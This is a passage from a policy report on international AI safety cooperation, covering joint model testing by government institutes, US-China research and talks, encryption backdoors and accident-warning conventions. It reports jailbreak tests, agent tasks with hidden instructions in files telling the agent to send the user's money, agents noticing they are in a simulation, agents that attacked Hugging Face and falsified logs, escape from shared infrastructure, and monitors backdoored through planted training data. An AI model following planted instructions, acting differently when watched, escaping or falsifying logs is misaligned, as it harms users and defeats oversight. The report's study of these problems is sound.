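The case for withholding development knowledge rests on the parts that remain secret. Neither an open-weight model nor a technical report contains the full data recipe or the experience of the people who ran the training. A follower has to use time and computing power to rediscover these, and if progress is speeding up, as RAND argued, a lead of even a few months may be valuable. Military use is another reason to withhold, as Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from leading American models to train systems for defence.

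Distillation may support this view. On the day the advisory appeared, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent argued that China can "never get ahead" because it copies American models. He exaggerated, since a company can copy in one area and innovate in another. But if Chinese firms rely on American models as heavily as the agencies claim, American companies still know how to do something that Chinese firms don't.

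People who think events have made any agreement obsolete can argue that the United States no longer decides alone what the rest of the world receives. If it withholds a model, a developing country can download a Chinese one a few months later, without accepting any conditions, and adapt it as it likes. Secrecy then loses the United States customers and influence without keeping the capability scarce. This argument is convincing for finished models somewhat behind the frontier and for general methods already in print. It is weaker for the newest models and for engineering practice, because the leading companies still keep these to themselves and remain ahead.

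A bargain over development knowledge would therefore have to cover a narrower set of goods than Atoms for Peace did, chiefly early access and practical skill. It would also need China among the suppliers. Nuclear exporters could enforce stricter conditions after India's test because they coordinated their rules. If a similar group for AI left China out, a state that the group refused to help could still download Chinese model weights.

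## Shared risk assessment and joint testing of AI models

States share knowledge about the risks of AI more readily than knowledge of how to build it. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union jointly test AI models. China takes part in joint scientific assessments of AI risks, but not in these tests.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a shared scientific account of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The second edition concluded that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially and that methods of managing them were improving but still insufficient.

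Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that more than 100 independent experts contributed to that edition and had full discretion over its content. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel, which gave Bengio technical feedback only. Neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy. Britain has somewhat more influence over the process than other governments, since it commissioned the report and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

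These rules make it easier for rivals to take part. On the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summary of each report line by line, so a single objecting state can delay a sentence. A government that dislikes a sentence in the AI report can have its nominee argue against it but cannot remove it. However, no government has committed itself to the findings.

The United States declined to back the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, as Bengio confirmed when it appeared. The writers could still use everything that American companies and universities publish, so they probably lost little evidence. But according to the British government's 2025 notice on the report, panel members are supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries, and the United States no longer has anyone with that task.

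### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly established a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Minkara of the UN's Washington office writes that its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and will serve until February 2029. They must produce an annual report that will "synthesize and analyse existing research", according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

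In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments to the UN's AI panel and lost by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations. Only Paraguay sided with it, while China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate, Newsday reported. She was objecting to the UN's role, not to the risk of leaking secrets. The United States also has less to gain from the panel than most countries, because its own companies and universities produce much of the research that the panel will summarise. A country without an AI industry gets expert advice that it could not easily pay for itself.

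The panel presented its first publication, a Preliminary Report, to governments in Geneva in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations says the members wrote it in a personal capacity and covered seven domains. According to IISD, they warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Bengio's group had reached a similar conclusion five months earlier, but this is not strong independent confirmation because both groups drew on much the same research.

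Neither group can demand internal test results from a company or intelligence assessments from a government. If a state volunteered a secret finding, experts from rival states would see it, and the writers could not cite it in a public report. Readers can therefore look up the evidence for each claim but have no way to know which dangerous findings companies and governments have withheld.

### A network of testing institutes

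Government institutes can learn things that no published paper contains, because they run AI models themselves. In November 2024, institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its mission statement (2024), the network described its members as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and that suggest solutions.

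The British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the members had renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and that Britain had become its coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped the word "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. NIST (2026), the agency that houses the American institute, wrote that the institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. A country can do that and still cooperate on measurement, since American companies that sell models abroad benefit if foreign testers use methods that the American government helped to write. The new name also describes the network's earlier work fairly well, because its joint tests had always focused more on how to test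 models than on whether a particular model was safe.

To run a joint test, the members choose a risk and one or more models. They take questions or tasks from existing benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed way of scoring), and native speakers translate them where necessary. One institute usually leads by trying out the settings and running the test, and others may repeat parts of it or vary the conditions. Another AI model often marks the answers, and people at each institute check its marks. The members then compare results, look for the cause of any disagreement and publish what they learned.

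### Three scores for the same model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, in a pilot exercise in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores each institute recorded on two public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to check whether the model makes something up.

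| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Method on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions and four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning |

The F1 score combines the share of the model's answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model gives. The institutes knew that leading models already did very well on these benchmarks, but they wanted to learn about testing rather than about Llama.

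On GSM8K, Singapore's original score was 6.5 points below the American one, although the two teams had given the model the same eight worked examples. Specialists from the three institutes, who met every week, exchanged their code and records and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in the answer length they allowed and in how their programs extracted the final answer. A model that reasons at length can reach the limit before it states its answer, and a program that extracts the wrong part of the response will mark a correct answer wrong. After they corrected for these differences, the scores were within 1.6 points of each other.

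The gap on SQuAD2.0 came from a difference in method, not a mistake. The Americans spent extra time improving their instructions and had the model reason step by step, and their score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. A model's score depends partly on how hard the tester tries to get good answers from it, unlike the yield of the nuclear explosion that American and Soviet scientists both measured in 1988. If the three governments had agreed on a limit of 80 points, Llama would have been over it in the American test and under it in the British and Singaporean tests. A government that wanted its model to look weak could put little effort into the instructions and still describe its method truthfully.

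The American institute also tested Llama in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, and the members concluded that they needed native speakers to make such comparisons fair.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The network's next exercise gave those native speakers a larger role. In February 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced tests of Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

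The members started with about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. They translated each prompt into some or all of nine other languages (Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu), producing more than 6,000 translations. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and a third model judged whether each response was acceptable. People at the institutes then judged the responses in the languages they knew.

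The human reviewers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's responses on average and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The network did not disclose which score belonged to which model, so a government could not use the result to decide whether to allow either of them. Safeguards generally worked slightly better in English than in other languages, except on privacy, where they worked less well in English than in several others. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

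The model that served as judge disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Most often, they disagreed about responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked about using it for a DNA test. The response mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted the response because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

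National law also affected the results. Canadian reviewers noted that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test whether a model respected copyright in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired. States can therefore apply the same test of harmful behaviour honestly and still disagree about what counts as harm. The United States and China would probably disagree much more, for instance over which political answers a model should refuse to give.

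Britain also ran Mistral Large on two sets of hacking tasks, in consultation with other members. One was the public benchmark Cybench, and the other was an internal benchmark that France had developed and shared. Japan and South Korea provided translations to see whether the language of the prompt affected the model's hacking ability. The network's announcement describes the settings for these tests but gives no scores.

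### Testing agents

The network published its third exercise, on agents, in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The American institute did not take part, but the participants used a version of Cybench that the institute had adapted and made public.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of messages, one of which contained a password. The testers simulated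 all the tools, so the agents sent no real money or data.

A large closed model passed an average of 46 per cent of the tasks across the languages, and a smaller open-weight model passed 23 per cent. These rates are far below those in the previous exercise, but the models and tasks were different. Agents could also fail without doing anything dangerous. In English, they failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks, often because they used a tool incorrectly or the tool was faulty. Two other models served as judges and disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the language.

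Some agents also recognised that they were in a simulation. The testers noticed at least seven such cases in English. In one case, the agent created a fake identity as instructed and then advised the user to handle such simulations responsibly. If an agent does something only because it recognises the simulation, the test may not show what it would do in real use.

The British institute led the work on hacking. It worked with Australia and the EU's AI Office to run two open-weight models on the 40 tasks of Cybench and the 79 easier tasks of another benchmark, Intercode. The three changed one setting at a time to see which ones mattered. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Removing one of the agent's tools or rewording its instructions made no significant difference. Agents solved almost no additional tasks when they could process twice as much text before having to stop.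 More randomness in the choice of words made one of the models less successful, but Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E in their detailed analysis and as Model F in their summary.

The testers also found faults in the tasks. One set of instructions told the agent to open a file called encrypt.txt when the file was called encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed as a result. Another task required a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A search of the records found signs of such technical problems in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The agents could have worked around many of these problems, so not all of those failures were caused by the test. But a government that received only the final score from a rival would not know that the model might be more capable than it appeared.

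### What the network has agreed on

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance on best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for independent testers who work for companies and governments. It addresses the problem that the pilot had uncovered on SQuAD2.0. It advises testers who compare models to score all of them by the same rules. Testers may give each model different instructions to find out the most it can do, but they should record every change and its effect on the results.

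The guidance covers only tests that a computer can mark, and mainly tests of ability. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, most questions specific to agents, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with an AI system and without it, for instance with only an internet search. Uplift studies are the most direct way to find out whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon. Secrecy may be one reason for these gaps, but the network also explains that new testers will probably begin with automated tests, and it may cover other kinds later. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the next guidance.

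Members have also discussed how much testers should make public. The Canadian institute recommends publishing a test's purpose, methods and limitations but withholding details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or make the test less valid (*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department). According to UK AISI's summary, these details include test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, and successful jailbreaks. Some secrecy would be necessary even between close allies, because a model can memorise the answers if the questions get into its training data, and the test then no longer measures ability.

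### The closer arrangement between Britain and the United States

In April 2024, before the network existed, the British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on testing advanced AI. Their institutes would align their methods, carry out at least one joint test of a publicly available model and explore staff exchanges. They would also share information about the capabilities and risks of AI models. Such memoranda are not normally legally binding.

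The network has also produced common methods and joint tests, but the two institutes went further by testing models before companies released them. In 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then o1. Both evaluations covered biological and hacking capabilities. None of the network's three exercises covered biology, even though the network listed chemical and biological capabilities among the areas where accurate tests matter most in its February 2025 announcement.

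Britain and the United States are both home to leading AI companies. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) describes this as part of what sets their institutes apart from other members. The companies voluntarily gave the two institutes early access to their models, and might have been less willing if the results had gone automatically to eight other members, some of which support competing companies. The British and American governments also have decades of practice in exchanging secret intelligence, so they did not have to invent rules for handling a dangerous finding.

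Thurnherr argues that both institutes would benefit from sharing some categories of information with the network, withholding others and deciding on the rest case by case. Companies have considered a similar system for biological tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information into what everyone may see, what only trusted expert networks may see and what should remain private. Information moves to a wider group only if there is high confidence that sharing it will neither help anyone cause harm nor draw attention to a danger. Such a system makes it hardest to share the findings that another government would most want to know about.

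The British and American institutes published reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but outsiders cannot tell how much else they share. Outsiders can check the network's tests of named open-weight models much more easily, because they can put the public questions to the same model again.

### China outside the network

China has a nominee on the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel and voted for the UN panel, but it does not belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. In February 2025, a group of Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the institutes abroad. China's July 2025 action plan supported a central role for the UN, where China has a vote and the United States cannot choose the members. The proposed US-China exchange on testing practice would be separate from the network.

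China is excluded from the network but still has access to most of its written knowledge. The network has published its reports and guidance, and the questions from the language exercise, including the Mandarin ones, are available online. A laboratory in Shanghai could repeat much of the work, but it could not pick up the tacit knowledge that specialists gained in weekly meetings, where they compared their records and found out why their scores differed.

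Admitting China to exercises like these would probably reveal little that helps developers, since the Americans' basic technique on SQuAD2.0, step-by-step reasoning, was already common knowledge. A more serious objection is that the other members might speak less freely about their own tests with Chinese officials in the room. They could avoid this by keeping sensitive subjects for smaller meetings, much as Britain and the United States already do within the network. China could then help test open-weight models on public benchmarks without seeing anything its own researchers cannot download. Both sides could learn to trust each other's methods through such tests, but the results would not show whether either has an unreleased model that could help someone build a weapon.

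## Joint safety research by American and Chinese scientists

China is outside the network of testing institutes, but American and Chinese scientists write papers together without waiting for their governments. Bucknall and colleagues present counts showing that, from 2017 to 2022, American AI safety researchers published more often with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country. Even so, most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

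More recent figures cover AI research as a whole. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* reports that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, or 2.7 per cent, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. In 2024 the figure was 134 of 4,497, or 3 per cent, so the number of joint papers barely changed while the conference grew. The counts are approximate, because the journalist used an AI model to write the search programs and checked only as many results as he could by hand. They also understate contact between American and Chinese scientists, because a Chinese scientist at an American university counts as American. Roughly half of the papers in 2025 came from researchers with a Chinese academic background, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*.

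American researchers have more potential Chinese partners for safety work than before. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Chinese companies have been slower to report on the safety of their own models. Only five of ten leading developers published safety test results with any model they released over the past year.

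The two governments offer this work little support. Their 1979 agreement on science and technology lapsed in August 2024. In December they extended it for five years, but only for basic research between government bodies. The US State Department said the agreement would not help to develop critical and emerging technologies, which the US government considers to include AI. Researchers at American and Chinese universities can still write papers together, but an official joint programme on AI safety would probably need a separate agreement.

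### What the scientists have agreed on

Scientists and policy experts from the two countries also meet in unofficial talks, which diplomats call "Track II". Scientists met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. Participants have included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

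Their statements have become more specific over time. In 2023 the scientists called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The next statement, which *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes, warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It also proposed "red lines", such as a ban on AI systems that can copy themselves or deceive their creators. In Venice the scientists considered how to enforce such limits. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they wanted developers to show their own national authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. They also called for independent research on how to verify safety claims. The Shanghai meeting dealt with misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

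No government or company has to follow these statements. People already worried about AI were more likely to attend, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other Chinese or American scientists think.

Other talks have had some effect on official policy. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds since 2019 and updated a joint glossary of AI terms in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. A shared glossary is useful because officials who use "control" or "incident" in different senses can believe they agree when they don't. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits the Brookings and Tsinghua talks with helping to prepare the governments' own meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

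### Four areas of research and their dangers

Bucknall and colleagues asked where rivals could work together on technical safety research. They judged four areas by whether the work could advance AI capability everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other secrets or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

Verification research develops ways to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Such a method does not make any model more capable, and the partners can restrict it to facts they have already agreed to disclose. Building a checking device into a country's chips poses more danger to other secrets, because engineers may need to understand the chips in detail. A partner could also hide a flaw in the device and use it to fake compliance.

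Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Bucknall and colleagues see minimal danger of any kind in protocols, because these mostly record what both sides already know, but they acknowledge that countries have used standards bodies to favour their own companies. Developers in both countries already have protocols that specialists could compare. Several American companies have published frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities, and 17 Chinese companies have signed safety commitments that a state-run research institute drew up.

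Infrastructure includes the computers and software researchers use. If the two countries shared a computing centre for safety experiments, either could use it to train a dangerous model. The other might notice, which limits how far one side could get ahead. But connecting the centre to existing national systems could reveal how those systems work, and a partner could plant a backdoor. Software for running tests, such as the British institute's Inspect, carries much less risk.

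Evaluation means testing what models can do and how safely they behave. The partners could compare how often models make false statements, without revealing anything sensitive. But a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons draws on guarded knowledge, and a developer who wants that capability could use the scores to improve it. The prompting techniques that testers use can also improve a rival's products. If the partners test an unreleased model together, one of them might tamper with it.

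The ratings of Bucknall and colleagues are as follows.

| Area | Advances capability everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
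| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols, because partners in those areas mainly confirm or write down what they already know. They do not advise against cooperating in the other two areas.

### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are the judgement of 22 experts. Bucknall and colleagues explain their reasons, but they do not define how much danger counts as "moderate" or test the ratings against past joint projects. No area scores worse than moderate on any measure, so the differences are small.

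Bucknall and colleagues also rate the areas inconsistently. Some verification research could reveal ways to make models more capable, but they rate that danger as minimal because partners can avoid such work. Partners can also avoid the sensitive parts of evaluation by testing for bias instead of weapons knowledge, as they recommend, yet they base their rating of evaluation on those sensitive parts. If they had disregarded avoidable risks in both areas, evaluation would look nearly as easy to cooperate on as verification. The table is therefore more useful for choosing projects within an area than for choosing between areas.

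Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave out the benefits. This omission matters most for protocols, since writing down common knowledge is safe largely because nobody learns much from it. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, ranks approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities among the most valuable things the two countries could share, and calls such discussions "delicate but doable". He would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability, and thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. This is a better rule than looking at danger alone, but nobody can yet measure safety precisely enough to apply it. Even the American and British institutes scored the same model quite differently in their pilot exercise.

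Most evidence on the benefits of joint research is about AI in general rather than AI safety. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found that the two countries' joint papers had more impact, measured by citations, than those either wrote without the other. A widely cited paper might make models safer or only more powerful, and an American official who wants to keep a lead over China could see the result as a reason to discourage joint work.

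Bucknall and colleagues published their assessment in April 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They rated the opportunities for harm with a partner who misuses shared equipment in mind. Anyone planning a joint test now also has to consider harm caused by the model being tested. An agent that escaped from a shared computing centre might reach both countries' networks, and each government could suspect the other of letting it out. The "moderate" rating therefore seems too low for infrastructure that runs powerful agents.

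The attack also strengthens the case for American and Chinese scientists to compare systems that monitor and restrain AI agents. Bucknall and colleagues suggested that rivals could do this with less danger than testing the models themselves. The agents in July falsified logs, so both countries need monitoring that an agent cannot tamper with.

Politics has made protocols harder to agree on. Under the American AI Action Plan of July 2025, agencies are to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, according to China Focus. The two countries would normally agree on standards in those bodies, so even technically harmless topics can be difficult for officials to discuss.

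In November 2026, a team of Chinese and Western researchers set out ways to turn goals for AI governance into claims that the other side can check (Shih, Song and colleagues, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, 2026). They say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. The paper shows that such cooperation is possible, but it does not independently confirm the ratings in the 2025 assessment, because two members of the team had also worked on that assessment. If the methods worked, they would answer the second part of an objection by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who said of Chinese promises on AI, "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (quoted in Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

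### Where American and Chinese documents overlap

Shared interests also affect which joint projects are practical. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for shared interests in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. They read each document in its original language and labeled 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two researchers then separately rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

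They found strong overlap on two risks: unreliable systems and users who get too little information about the system they are dealing with. Documents from both countries also support consultation with companies and outside experts, and the use of AI to improve safety, for instance by detecting cyberattacks. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, testing and the registration of powerful models, and weak on privacy, legal liability and the duty to disclose information.

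The two countries' concerns overlap most on ordinary product safety, which each has reason to pursue on its own. They sometimes use similar words for different concerns about the most serious dangers. A Chinese state research institute tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but listed it with gambling and pornography as illegal content. In the American documents, the question is how much more an AI system would help someone make a weapon than the internet already does. A model that refuses to name a chemical could pass the Chinese test but still fail the American one if it helps a user solve a laboratory problem. The two countries would have to agree on what they wanted to find out before they could test models together.

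Documents from both countries also express concern about the theft of model weights. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore recommend that the governments discuss how to keep advanced AI away from criminals and terrorists. A shared fear of such groups helped the nuclear laboratories to cooperate.

They also suggest official talks on evaluating models for capabilities that matter to national security, although Siddiqui was a lead author of the assessment that rated evaluation as one of the harder areas. The two positions are compatible if the governments discuss which dangers to test for and which results should cause alarm, but don't share their test questions. This would be cooperation on a protocol, in the earlier assessment's terms.

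The American half of the comparison is out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the areas of common ground are not necessarily those where dialogue would be most valuable.

In *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan of Brookings doubts that the two sides have as much in common as American safety experts assume. He writes that Chinese leaders worry more about political unrest and harm to children than about AI escaping human control. Chinese companies see little reason to slow down, he adds, because they have less computing power and expect AI that rapidly improves itself to be a long way off. But he also notes that Chinese officials have started to take cyberattacks by AI more seriously, especially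 since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. This makes defence against such attacks a more promising subject for joint research than it was when Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents.

### Sabotage of shared tools: two encryption standards

A government that uses a tool built with a rival has to ask whether the rival has hidden something in it. Cryptographers have long faced this problem, because intelligence agencies have both the skill to improve an encryption standard and a motive to weaken it.

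In 1997 the American standards agency, NIST, invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher, a method for encrypting data, to replace the ageing federal standard. Many users had distrusted the old cipher because its designers at IBM and the National Security Agency (NSA) would not explain how they had chosen the numbers in its central tables. For more than ten years, outsiders could not tell whether those numbers had been chosen to strengthen the cipher or to weaken it. Around 1990, independent researchers discovered a powerful method of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. The designers had known about the method and kept it secret.

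NIST ran the new contest openly. It published fifteen designs, and the competing teams spent two years trying to break each other's. Cryptographers found an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry at the same conference where its designers presented it. In 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). They had derived its central table from a short formula, which left little room to hide anything. The US government later approved this foreign design for protecting its top-secret information.

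A standard that NIST published in 2006 included Dual_EC_DRBG, an NSA program for generating the unpredictable numbers that encryption needs. The program relies on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, whose values the standard listed without a convincing explanation. At each step, the program holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the first coordinate of the point sQ and uses the first coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

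This is safe if nobody knows how P and Q are related. But whoever chose them could have picked a number d and set P = dQ. That person could reconstruct sQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing part. Multiplying sQ by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007, but they could not prove that anyone had d. NIST kept the program in the standard until newspapers reported in 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. Intruders had already exploited the weakness in 2012 by secretly replacing Q with their own value in firewalls made by the American company Juniper. Distrust of the NSA persisted, and in 2018 the international standards organisation ISO declined to adopt two of the agency's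 newer ciphers, although independent researchers had found no backdoor in them.

The two cases suggest that partners who build AI tools together should explain every arbitrary choice in a design and let competing experts attack the design. Partners also need the right to reject a part that nobody can explain, since six years passed between the warning about Dual_EC_DRBG and NIST's advice to stop using it. As a further safeguard, each country could build its own version from a common design, much as Russian and American engineers built separate monitors for warhead containers and then tested each other's.

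These precautions suit software that people write line by line, such as a program that runs tests or checks a claim about computing power. They offer much less protection when part of the tool is a trained AI model, such as one that monitors agents for suspicious behaviour. No designer can justify each of the model's billions of weights, so a backdoor would be far harder to find than a suspicious pair of points. Each country could train its own monitor, but if both used the same data, one partner could have planted examples in it that train both monitors to overlook a particular signal.

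Openness also has a drawback for AI evaluations that it does not have for ciphers. Everyone can know how AES works because its users need to keep only a short key secret, and they can replace it instantly. An AI evaluation's questions must stay secret, and if they leak, experts may need months to write new ones. Partners could publish the program that runs the test and keep the questions private, but then each would have to trust the other's questions.

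Review also takes time. NIST needed almost five years from announcing its contest to publishing the final standard, and it could draw on a large community of professional codebreakers. Far fewer specialists work on AI verification, and the systems they want to check change every few months. NIST also never had to persuade a rival government to accept the result. No Chinese team entered, and although Chinese engineers can inspect every step of AES, Beijing still promotes its own cipher.

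## Warning a rival of an accident: the 1986 nuclear convention and the US-China AI channel

A government can warn a rival about an accident just by sending an honest message in time, without letting the rival's scientists into its laboratories or running software they wrote. In 1986, after the Soviet Union failed to warn its neighbours about Chernobyl, states took on a duty to warn each other of nuclear accidents. Forty years later, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for messages about AI incidents, but their public statements contain almost none of the rules in the nuclear convention.

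### What the convention requires

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later a radiation alarm went off at a nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish officials asked Moscow what had happened. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening. Other governments had lost two days in which they could have prepared to test milk or hand out iodine tablets. In May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international warning system, and on 26 September states adopted a convention establishing one. It entered into force on 27 October, thirty days after three states had agreed to be bound by it, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

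The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (text from the Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to give notice when an accident meets two conditions. The accident must involve one of the listed facilities or activities, such as a nuclear reactor, a plant that makes or treats reactor fuel, or a shipment of radioactive waste. It must also have caused, or be capable of causing, a release across a border that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

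The state must notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith", giving the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then "promptly" supply further facts, such as the facility involved, the assumed cause, and the quantity, composition and height of the release. It also reports the weather forecast, monitoring results and any measures to protect people outside the site. The convention sets no deadline in hours for either step. The state owes only the facts it has at the time and must add to them as it learns more. This rule is sensible because a government that waits until it is sure of the cause will warn its neighbours too late.

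Most of these facts concern the consequences of the accident. A rival learns where the plume is heading but little about how the reactor was built, which helps explain why governments could agree within months. A state can also give information in confidence, which limits how recipients may use it. Every party must name a contact point that is on duty at all times.

The list does not include nuclear weapons. Article 3 allows states to report other accidents voluntarily, and the five nuclear powers of the time declared that they would report accidents involving weapons. When Egypt ratified the convention, it said it read the first two articles in light of other governments' official declarations, according to the IAEA. But breaking such a declaration does not breach the convention. Even the binding duties are hard to enforce, because the convention gives nobody the right to inspect a suspected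 site. One party can take another to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out of this, and North Korea did so when it signed.

### Ruthenium in 2017 and Nyonoksa in 2019

In early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission. No state had reported an accident, and none did so when the IAEA asked. In November the French radiation protection institute, IRSN, used wind data to estimate that the material had escaped in the last week of September, between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's weather service then confirmed very high readings in the southern Urals, not far from the Mayak reprocessing plant. Rosatom, the state company that runs the plant, denied that an accident had happened there. In 2019 a large group of scientists led by Olivier Masson of IRSN concluded that the ruthenium had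 come from a reprocessing plant, most probably Mayak, but Russia has not accepted this conclusion.

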